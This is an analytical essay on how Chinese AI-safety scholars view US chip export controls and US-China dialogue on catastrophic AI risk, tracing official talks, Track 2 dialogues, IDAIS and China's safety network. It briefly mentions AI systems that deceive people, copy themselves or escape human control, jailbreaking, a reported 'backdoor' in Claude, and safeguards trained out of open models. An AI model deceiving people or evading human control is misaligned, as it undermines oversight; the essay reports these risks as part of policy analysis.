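# Chinese AI safety scholars on US chip export controls and cooperation against catastrophic AI risk

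## The scholars, the chip controls and the argument

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Washington justifies the restrictions on national security grounds. Some AI companies and researchers also argue, on safety grounds, that limiting chips is a way to keep dangerous AI from arriving too fast or falling into the wrong hands. But several Chinese scholars who take the dangers of AI seriously think the restrictions, or at least the rivalry they are part of, damage the trust and contacts that both countries need to prevent a catastrophe. Catastrophe here means mass harm, for instance from an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack or from systems that escape human control. "Frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, cause the most concern.

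The Chinese experts in this dispute include computer scientists, a retired diplomat, professors of international relations and the head of a small social enterprise, and they do not all make the same claim.

### What the controls restrict

AI models learn by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and this processing power is called compute. The US rules forbid the sale to China of chips above set performance thresholds, or require a licence for it. They also cover much of what China would need to make such chips itself. In an August interview, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai says the 2024 additions were high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that feeds an AI chip), more manufacturing equipment, and software tools. Some rules also bind foreign firms, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly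 Illusion of Control* recounts how this drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute unwillingly. The restrictions also change over time, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that the American firm Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China subject to a 25 percent fee (Babic and Wong, 2026).

The safety argument starts from compute governance, the idea that anyone who wants to steer AI development should begin with chips, because they are the easiest ingredient of a frontier model to count and withhold. With fewer chips, Chinese developers train weaker models, or train the same models later. American developers then hold a capability lead, the time by which their best models are ahead of China's. They can use part of that time to test and fix their models without fear that a rival will overtake them. This last step depends on how developers choose to use the lead, and they may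 just as well use it to go faster.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of the controls. Babic and Wong report that he considers them essential to slowing China's development. According to the Cairo Review essay, he warned in 2017 of a US-China race that could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

### Track 1, Track 2 and IDAIS

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. American and Chinese officials held Track 1 talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no further round took place before Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume them. Track 2 talks are unofficial, held among scholars, former officials and other experts who cannot commit their governments. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. Xiao, Sun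 and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count fourteen rounds, which produced three reports on terminology. Sun Chenghao, one of the contributors, sees Track 2 as a way to build "expert consensus that can eventually support official talks".

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together to agree joint statements on AI risk. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that these statements warn of existential risks to humanity from advanced AI that goes rogue or serves malicious people. IDAIS has no authority over governments or companies, but others can cite its statements, which are signed by well-known scientists from China and the West.

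### The scientists and the international-relations scholars

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is one of the main conveners of IDAIS and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. At a Shanghai conference in 2024 he said that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council of possible human extinction from AI, and directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, another IDAIS signatory, was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio.

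These men write and speak mostly about the risks themselves, as do the three other senior scientists whose views *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* surveys. Huang Tiejun has discussed machines that surpass the human brain since 2015, Zhou Bowen wants safety to advance at the same rate as capability, and Zhang Bo worries about neural networks that nobody can properly control. Neither these views nor a signature on an IDAIS statement amounts to a position on chip controls, although it is easy to mistake Chinese scientists' fear of catastrophic AI for a claim that export controls make catastrophe more likely.

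The texts on controls come mainly from scholars of international relations and security. Two of them work at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Chinese host of the Brookings dialogue. Xiao Qian is its deputy director, and Sun Chenghao heads its US-EU programme. Sun has about 900,000 followers on the social media site Weibo, according to ITIF's *Sun Chenghao*. Cai Cuihong is a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies and deputy director of the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG). These scholars have expertise in relations between governments but rely on others for technical knowledge. Xiao, for example, takes her list of risks from the International AI Safety Report.

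A similar division appeared in Geneva. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

Xue Lan is a policy scholar who leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xiao is vice dean. By mid-2025 he had also signed two of the three existing IDAIS statements. Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that helps companies with safety frameworks and explains Chinese AI policy to foreigners. In his best-known argument for Western readers, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, he disputes the belief that China does not care about safety and that America therefore need not either.

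### Ties to the state

CISS states that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors", and the director of its management committee is a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee. It runs mainly on donations. CISS's *Support Us* lists helping Chinese scholars to "amplify China's voice" among the things donors can pay for. CISS's founding chairperson, Fu Ying, joined the Foreign Ministry in 1978, served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, and was a vice minister until 2013, according to CISS's *Fu Ying*.

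Tsinghua as a whole is close to China's leadership. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese academics are major channels for policy ideas and often advise senior leaders, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu, Yao, Xue and Zeng all helped build CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which appeared in 2025. Fudan's CGAIG, led by the university's president, began work in July 2025 with what it calls strong support from the Shanghai city government.

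Concordia AI is formally the most independent of these bodies, and its *AI Safety in China #1* describes it as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". But Tse said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Chinese AI*) that his staff sit on national standards committees and advise government bodies. GovAI's *Brian Tse* also lists expert posts at China's AI Industry Alliance and at the national think tank of its science association. An organisation that needs this kind of access has reasons to be careful even if the government doesn't fund it.

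*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* offers a sensible rule for reading these scholars' work. Prominent people in China generally avoid public statements that conflict with Party guidelines, and some repeat messages on instruction, but they have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership has not settled on a view. Catastrophic AI risk has been one such fairly open subject. Many of the scientists' warnings are also in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to be a show for foreigners.

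Chip controls are different, because Beijing firmly and publicly opposes them. A Party mouthpiece has attacked them as part of a "zero-sum mentality", according to the South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI iron curtain, China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, and the scholars use similar terms. A CISS scholar who criticises the controls may be entirely sincere, but the criticism carries no risk and does not independently confirm the government's complaint. Sentences that are awkward for Beijing are more informative, as are places where a scholar could have attacked the controls and did not. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), for example, Xiao complains that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the renewed official talks.

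### The argument as a chain

The argument, pieced together from several texts, has five links, and each needs its own evidence. First, Beijing sees the controls as containment. Second, trust falls. Third, official and expert channels narrow. Fourth, shared evaluation becomes harder, whether the two countries test models for dangerous capabilities jointly or test them separately by agreed methods and exchange results. Fifth, risks that neither country can handle alone go unmanaged.

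Beijing sees American policy as containment, and this is the easiest part of the argument to establish. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao writes that people in China widely see a strategic intent to hold back the country's development behind Washington's talk of security. This is hardly a misunderstanding, since supporters of the controls openly want to slow Chinese AI. It is less clear how much the chip controls added to this perception. Cai traces the pressure on Chinese technology to Trump's first term, when Washington put the telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List of restricted firms, years before the 2022 chip rules. Xiao's article refers to American AI policy in general and does not mention chips.

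Xiao also explains how low trust would block cooperation. Each side judges any joint initiative by whether it helps the other, so even risks that both acknowledge seldom lead to practical work. She claims that Western security thinking expects rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy tends to want trust first. If she is right, the same fall in trust discourages cooperation more in Beijing than in Washington. However, she gives no cases to support the contrast, and her own proposals weaken the argument. She recommends limited technical cooperation whose purpose is "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". If such cooperation can work between countries that distrust each other, a loss of trust need not prevent it.

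Chip controls are one of many grievances that lower trust, and some of the others come from the Chinese side. By September 2026 Xiao was listing American accusations that Chinese firms had distilled US models (trained their own models on the outputs of American ones), talk of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, restrictions on Chinese robots, and a Chinese finding of a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude.

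Evidence on whether channels between China and the US remain open is mixed. Official talks lapsed for two years. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (May 2026), Xiao said that Track 2 dialogues had continued quietly through the worst of the tension, and CISS records another round with Brookings in New York in September. But that same month she wrote that chances for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly had become "increasingly limited", and that some had to worry whether attending a technical meeting would make later travel harder. Both statements can be true, because organised dialogues among a small circle can survive while ordinary contact dwindles between the working researchers who would have to run joint tests.

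Cai is the most specific about shared evaluation. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), she accepts common test formats, shared risk terms and exchanges on methods. She rejects the use of American test results as an international standard, and any evaluation that becomes a pretext for "intrusive audits of model weights", the numerical values that make up a trained model. The fear is that safety testing will become another means of control, and years of export restrictions could understandably feed that fear. But Cai does not make cooperation conditional on relief from those restrictions. In her August interview, she says advanced chips are among the subjects unlikely to be a focus of cooperation in the near term, but she still thinks limited joint work on risk assessment is possible.

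Some risks need cooperation more than others. Each government can test its own companies' models for help with biological weapons without the other's permission. But Xiao repeatedly gives the example of an AI system that malfunctions during a period of tension, leading the other side to mistake the failure for an attack and retaliate. Only an arrangement between the two countries, such as designated emergency contacts, can deal with that. The argument is therefore most persuasive for incidents and crisis communication, and weaker for dangers that a country can reduce at home.

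### How strong a claim

Much of the confusion about what "Chinese scholars say" comes from running together three claims of very different strength.

The boldest claim is that the controls make cooperation impossible. A critic of US policy comes close to it in the 2025 Cairo Review essay, writing that American policy on AI and China "has blocked—and will continue to preclude" progress towards an international safety regime. Elsewhere in the essay, though, the critic discusses only what would follow "if" the attempt to contain China wrecked an agreement. Xiao, Sun and Cai do not go as far as the critic in their 2026 articles. A single counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility, and Sun cites one. In November 2024, two years into the controls, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Someone could still argue more narrowly that the controls make joint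 testing of frontier models impossible, but that would need separate evidence.

A more moderate claim is that the controls make cooperation harder. Xiao's May 2026 article comes close to this claim. She writes that if people interpret every AI advance as zero-sum, safety cooperation becomes "politically difficult precisely when it is most necessary". Earlier in the article she cites export controls as one sign of Washington's turn to rivalry, but she attributes the difficulty to the zero-sum outlook, not to the controls themselves. The claim that the controls hinder cooperation is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe the same two governments over the same years without them.

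The most modest of the three claims is about timing. In September 2026 Xiao suggested that official talks would go better if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". Under this proposal, governments could keep every existing control and still add new ones at other times. This claim is also the easiest to check, because the dates are public and readers can compare them to see whether talks stalled or went ahead after a new restriction.

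Some texts make none of these claims. In the CISS collection of June 2026, Sun mentions a lack of trust and verification problems, mostly in connection with nuclear arms, but requests nothing on chips. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai objects to using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange, but does not name export controls.

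## First controls and first talks, 2022 to 2024

### New chip rules and a shared stage

When the US Commerce Department announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, the American and Chinese governments had never held official talks devoted to AI. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) presented the controls as targeted measures against chips with military applications. The department tightened them on 17 October 2023. According to Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, the revision covered resale as well as sale, and China's foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

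Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who was in charge of those rules, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, took part in the opening session of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose 29 signatories acknowledged the risks of AI and promised to cooperate in identifying and reducing them. Wu also told the summit that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, took this as a reference to the chip restrictions. He was probably right, but in that sentence Wu was complaining about fairness and did not claim that the controls make AI more dangerous.

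Scientists also met that autumn, at the first IDAIS meeting. On 26 October, a paper co-authored by Andrew Yao and several other Chinese academics called for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that the Chinese academics had cleared it with officials first.

Western experts already disagreed about whether rivalry would prevent cooperation on AI risk. Robert Trager of Oxford pointed to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to while on bad terms. Drexel replied that American diplomats had tried to keep shared problems such as climate and space debris separate from the wider contest with China, but had found that Beijing kept putting the contest first. He also thought the controls might push China towards cooperation. If its leaders decided they could not keep pace without American chips, they might want strict international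 safety rules to slow the Americans down.

In November 2023, about a month after the US tightened its chip controls, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. In January 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agreed in Bangkok to hold the first round in the spring. Beijing had therefore both attended the Bletchley summit and agreed to talks despite the new controls. This counts against the claim that restrictions imposed just before a meeting always wreck it, though they may still make the meeting go worse.

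### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Before the Geneva talks, US officials told reporters they intended to keep AI risk and export controls separate. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reports that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and expected no particular deliverables. American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", but the officials still thought it worth opening a channel for communication. NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes an official as saying that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy to reduce the risk of miscalculation". The Biden administration therefore believed it could discuss AI risk while maintaining export controls, and it was willing to talk only if those controls were not negotiable.

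Before the first meeting in 2024, the same officials ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research. This complicates the argument that chip controls prevented the two countries from testing models together, since Washington had refused such work regardless of Beijing's view of the controls. It did so partly because of how it saw China's conduct. An official quoted in BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024) said that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

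Both governments published summaries afterwards. The White House issued *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese government's English website carried CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated the foreign ministry's post in full.

| | American summary | Chinese summary |
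|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Global governance | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The UN as main channel, with a widely accepted framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" against China in AI |
| The other side's complaint | Absent | Absent |
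| Reason to keep talking | Managing competition responsibly | Carrying out the San Francisco consensus |

China has officially objected to American restrictions. In CGTN's English version, China made clear its "solemn position" on them, which Geopolitechs translates as a "stern stance". Neither version mentions chips or export controls, but Manoj Harjani thought the words clearly referred to export controls in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The words could also cover other restrictions. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, recall that Biden had also restricted American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023.

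In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who were in the room told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly moved on to export controls. Drexel had speculated that Beijing might use safety rules to hold the Americans back. If this account is accurate, Beijing showed little interest in doing so and instead raised its disadvantage in chips as a grievance.

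It is questionable whether the Chinese delegation hijacked the meeting, since both sides came with a grievance and had agreed on a place to raise it. According to the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), they had agreed to discuss technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". American officials had used almost the same phrase on their press call, and they took the opportunity to complain about Chinese misuse of AI. The Americans seem to have been disappointed by how much of the meeting Beijing's grievance took up.

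### Sun Chenghao's three articles

Sun Chenghao of CISS wrote about the official talks three times in 2024, each time with a junior colleague, and his tone hardened over the year.

Sun and Liu (2024) published the first article, *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, on 5 February, three months before the Geneva talks. They wanted the talks to start gently, with AI terminology, each country's policy proposals, talent training and global governance. They also hoped for joint research projects and more contact between companies. They expected American technology policy to be hard to reverse in the short term. They said that balancing "hardware and regulatory cooperation" would be a serious challenge under the pressure of "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies.

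The article's closest reference to chips is the word "hardware." Elsewhere, they noted that America was stronger in computing power and algorithms while China was stronger in data. They presented this difference as a reason to cooperate, because each country had something the other lacked. They did not use it to criticize the controls, even though the controls were meant to preserve that American advantage. The article only weakly supports the claim that controls make cooperation harder.

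Two weeks after Geneva, Sun returned to the subject with Zhang in *Keeping the genie bottled*, an article in the state-run China Daily. Sun and Zhang (2024) listed three challenges to cooperation on AI governance. The first was American "suppression" of Chinese technology, including export controls on AI, which Sun and Zhang did not expect Washington to loosen soon. The others were America's technology alliances against China and the slow pace of regulation everywhere. Of the three articles, only this one names export controls. The claim is again that the controls make cooperation harder, but Sun and Zhang did not explain how.

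They took the controls as given and recommended regular talks and small pilot projects in areas of common concern. They also suggested adding AI to existing working groups on other subjects and building joint arrangements solid enough to outlast the coming US presidential election.

In *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (18 November 2024), Sun and Zhang explained how restrictions hurt cooperation. They wrote that the general mood and America's "comprehensive suppression strategy" in technology were "significantly dampening China's willingness to achieve cooperative outcomes in AI". They called it contradictory to hold a dialogue with China while suppressing it. They added that officials could not avoid the subject of bilateral tension, so the talks tended to stall on restrictions and sanctions before reaching the common risks.

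This is the firmest statement in Sun's 2024 articles, but it is still a version of the claim that restrictions make cooperation harder. Sun and Zhang did not say that talks were pointless, or that Washington had to lift any restrictions before the next round. They admitted that dialogue would probably not change "small yard, high fence" in the short term, but thought it could ease tension, clarify disagreements and reassure other countries. European governments, for example, worried that unmanaged rivalry between China and the United States would weaken AI governance everywhere.

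For the next round they proposed a clearer agenda. One half would cover the technology itself, starting with whether AI systems are reliable, controllable and explainable, and then the possible loss of control over "super artificial intelligence". The other half would cover its use, including misuse by criminals or terrorists, unemployment and military applications. Track 2 meetings would establish beforehand where the two sides agreed and differed, so that officials would not have to use their own meetings to do so.

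The argument about the agenda is weak in that its claim about what the dialogue "tends" to do rests on a single meeting, the only official round held by November 2024. Attendees also said that the Chinese side turned that meeting towards export controls, although Beijing could and did complain about them elsewhere. Sun and Zhang may well be right that the controls made China less willing to cooperate, and they are well placed to judge the mood in Beijing. But the stalling was partly Beijing's choice, and Beijing could have ended it without any change in American policy.

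### Brian Tse in Seoul

The second AI safety summit took place in Seoul later in May 2024. Brian Tse attended for Concordia AI, one of ten invited academic and civil society organisations, and spoke at the ministers' session. In remarks that Concordia AI published, he urged countries to agree on red lines, meaning risks that the international community would not tolerate. He cited five that scientists had recently agreed on at a meeting in Beijing, including AI systems that deceive people and systems that copy themselves without human help. He also called for shared protocols for responding when a system approached a red line.

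His second proposal, the one closest to shared evaluation, was continuous safety testing by an international network covering all the main centres of frontier AI development. He offered China's work as an example. At least one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were testing for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), while academic groups studied autonomy and misuse in chemistry and biology.

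Tse's remarks do not mention chips, so they support none of the three claims about controls. They do show that, in the second year of the controls, he thought a testing network with Chinese members was possible. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of that general kind, began in November 2024 without China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this exclusion unfortunate. The exclusion was a separate obstacle to joint testing, and easing the chip rules would not have removed it.

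The paper Yao co-authored in October 2023 also called for regulation. No argument about chips by Xue Lan or Zeng Yi has been found from these years, and neither should be counted as a supporter of any of the three claims for this period.

### From Geneva to Lima

After Geneva both governments expected to meet again. Sullivan visited Beijing in late August 2024, where he and Wang agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). In the same meeting Wang urged the United States to end its suppression of China in trade and technology, so Beijing's objections to the controls evidently did not stop it from agreeing to more talks. Sullivan also discussed AI safety with Xi on 29 August, according to the White House's *Readout of National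 Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*.

Unofficial contact was also growing. Besides the long-running dialogue between Tsinghua and Brookings, another had started under the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA). It held its second meeting by video on 7 August (CPIFA, *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*, 2024). The participants included Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

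In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only those decisions, so a military could accept it and still use AI to process warning data or plan operations. Some accounts overstate its scope. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, for instance, describes it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

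MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. The two negotiated only when and how to announce a policy that each favoured for its own reasons. The United States had made the commitment on its own in 2022, and RSIS notes that in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China to match it.

The Geneva talks' contribution to the nuclear statement is uncertain. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* presents the statement as a product of those talks, held in May. This is plausible because the talks gave officials a reason to work on the subject together, but neither government's summary of Geneva mentions nuclear weapons. Sullivan later called the statement "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could do something about AI. It remained their only concrete understanding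 on AI for well over a year, and Sun built on it in his 2026 proposals.

The statement refutes the claim that controls make all cooperation impossible, but it was close to the least demanding form of cooperation available, since it required no inspections, no exchange of technical information and no contact between the researchers who test models. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the same two governments could have tested a frontier model together.

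In December 2024, the month after the Lima meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, adding the restrictions on memory, equipment and software that Cai Cuihong lists. The second round of talks had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

### Why no second round followed

Contact and controls both increased over these two years, which suggests that controls did not simply shut contact down. They may still have done harm, because contact might have grown faster without them, and the official channel eventually lapsed.

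One explanation, from Sun and Zhang, is that the restrictions made Beijing less willing to engage and took up the agenda. The attendees' accounts of Geneva support the claim about the agenda. Sullivan adds that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. Chip controls must have strengthened that suspicion, although officials would suspect American safety proposals even without them. The explanation is harder to reconcile with August 2024, when Beijing agreed to a second round of talks even though two sets of controls were in force and Washington had made no concession on either.

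A second explanation is that China cared less about the risks. Sullivan thought Xi and Wang sincerely wanted some form of cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. He thought Chinese officials found talk of losing control of AI abstract because Chinese companies concentrated on using it in industry. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. Both accounts of China's views come from American officials. Still, low urgency would explain why a government might approve talks in principle and then do little to advance them.

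The make-up of the delegations may also have mattered. MacCarthy and Schonander, like the Carnegie Endowment, blame a mismatch between technical experts and foreign-policy officials, but this simplifies who took part. Yang Tao, who runs the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included representatives of the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The American leaders, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and their team included officials from the Commerce Department, which issues the chip rules.

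Analysts disagree even about how much expertise the American side had. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes the Geneva channel as the work of diplomatic and security generalists, and finds technical expertise "sorely lacking" there. On this account, the channel ended mainly because neither country had an institution with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results, so nobody could carry an agreement between leaders forward when an administration changed. If this is right, lifting the chip controls would not have saved the talks. In Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (August 2024), Karman Lucero similarly expected political and institutional limits to hold back the official dialogue, and he put more hope in unofficial channels.

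The US election is the simplest explanation. In May 2024 Harjani warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether, and Sun and Zhang mentioned the uncertainty of the election in both of their articles. Sullivan says he told the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

Timing alone may explain why there was no second round under Biden. The two governments needed six months to get from the San Francisco agreement to the Geneva meeting. At the same pace, a second round agreed in late August 2024 would have taken place around the end of February 2025, when Biden was already out of office. The decision then fell to a new president with other priorities. The controls could still have contributed, for example if Beijing would have pressed for an earlier date without them. There is no public evidence that Beijing was asked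 to meet in the autumn and refused because of the controls.

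## Paris, DeepSeek and China's own safety body, 2025

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in steps before answering, and let anyone download it. The release shook financial markets, and China's leaders, including Xi, quickly invited DeepSeek's chief executive to meet them, according to Singer and colleagues. More than two years into the chip controls, a Chinese model had come close to the best American ones, and supporters of the controls had to explain why they were still worth having.

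Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so before the end of the month, in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He argued that the cost of training a model of given ability falls steadily and that DeepSeek had roughly kept to this trend, so its success did not show that the controls had failed. He expected the most powerful future systems to need millions of chips, and he thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. He mainly feared Chinese military dominance, and said he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. His argument about the balance of power and the Chinese scholars' complaint about trust could both be right.

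US policy on AI safety was changing too. Trump took office on 20 January and rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours. The next day Ding Xuexiang, the top Chinese official for science and technology, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, top officials rarely use that label, and its use in finance has tended to coincide with real government action.

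### Fu Ying's third level of concern

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, spoke on 10 February 2025 at a forum that the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the Paris AI Action Summit, the successor to the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. She shared the session with Yoshua Bengio and with Alondra Nelson, who had advised the Biden administration on AI. Tsinghua CISS published her remarks as *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She made nearly the same argument in the South China Morning Post two days after the forum.

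She said people in China mostly think about AI safety on two levels. The first is the harm AI can do in use, for instance in finance or health care, which calls for regulation and technical fixes. The second is the risk from more advanced future systems. She proposed "geopolitical interference" as a third level.

She said that technology was improving exponentially while relations between China and the United States declined, and that the two lines had now crossed. American companies led in cutting-edge models, and China led in applying AI in the real economy. Judging by history, combining those strengths would be the best path to safe AI, but few people expected it to happen. Fu (2025) wrote in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* of "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress, poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". She also wrote that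 some major countries were "attempting to shut down collaborative platforms", but did not name the countries or platforms.

Neither text mentions chips, semiconductors or export controls. Her phrase about efforts to block China's progress applies equally well to the restrictions on Huawei and on American investment, though her readers would surely have thought of the chip rules. Two days after the panel, she met French journalists. China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025) reports that she objected to countries turning issues into security questions to weaken others, and insisted that nobody should use AI "to promote hegemony". She did not mention chips there either.

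Fu's concern seems to have been wider than the chip controls. By her own account, she discussed AI safety in Beijing in 2019 with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. She told them that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together. If the countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". This was three years before the first chip controls. Her argument about rivalry had hardly changed by 2025, though she had more American restrictions to point to.

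This is a version of the claim that American policy makes cooperation harder. She did not call cooperation impossible or ask Washington to lift any restrictions before talks could resume. She mostly attributed pessimism about cooperation to others. Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* quotes her as saying that "many are not optimistic" about it.

She gave no example of a joint project that American restrictions had stopped. She said that leading Chinese scientists remained in close touch with their foreign peers and broadly agreed with them about safety. If so, the damage in early 2025 was mostly to relations between governments, and contacts between scientists suffered less than her phrase about poisoned cooperation suggests.

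### The exchange with Bengio

Bengio and Fu disagreed in Paris about open-source AI, which had become a pressing subject because DeepSeek had just released its model openly. Fu argued that open release carries risks but lets outsiders find and fix weaknesses sooner, and that it suits a Chinese belief in developing AI for the benefit of the people. She was more worried about the opacity of some large companies' models. Bengio objected that bad actors could misuse open models, but he conceded that an open architecture makes potential problems easier to identify.

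Both accounts of the exchange come from Fu's side, so they may give his concession more prominence than he did. Neither includes a reply from him to her argument about geopolitics, so they don't show whether he agreed with it.

They were disagreeing about a real trade-off in openly releasing models. An American laboratory can download an open Chinese model and test it without Beijing's consent, so this part of the checking can continue when trust is low. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and a user with modest resources can train its safeguards away. DeepSeek later acknowledged this weakness in a peer-reviewed Nature article, Brian Tse told The Cognitive Revolution.

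### A counterpart for foreign safety institutes

Someone in Paris asked Fu why China had no AI safety institute, the kind of government body that Britain and the United States had set up in 2023 to test models and study their risks. She replied that China now had an equivalent, formed as a network so that many institutions could take part. The founders of this network, CnAISDA, presented it at another event on the sidelines of the summit.

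Chinese experts had been working towards a national safety body for over a year. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to Bletchley, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes in front of a Chinese delegation. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to say that they would like an institute too. The following month the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some put up websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Because the body was set up as a network, the government did not have to choose among them.

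Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads, hosted the launch. Xue introduced the association and Yao gave the keynote speech. Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
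| Government-affiliated think tanks | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, China Center for Information Industry Development |

The last member is an odd choice, since Singer and colleagues found it had little connection with AI. They suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development. It is also the lead coordinator for more than twenty industry organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

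The association mainly represents China abroad, and it also advises the government. Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association's website appeared to exist only in English and listed a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

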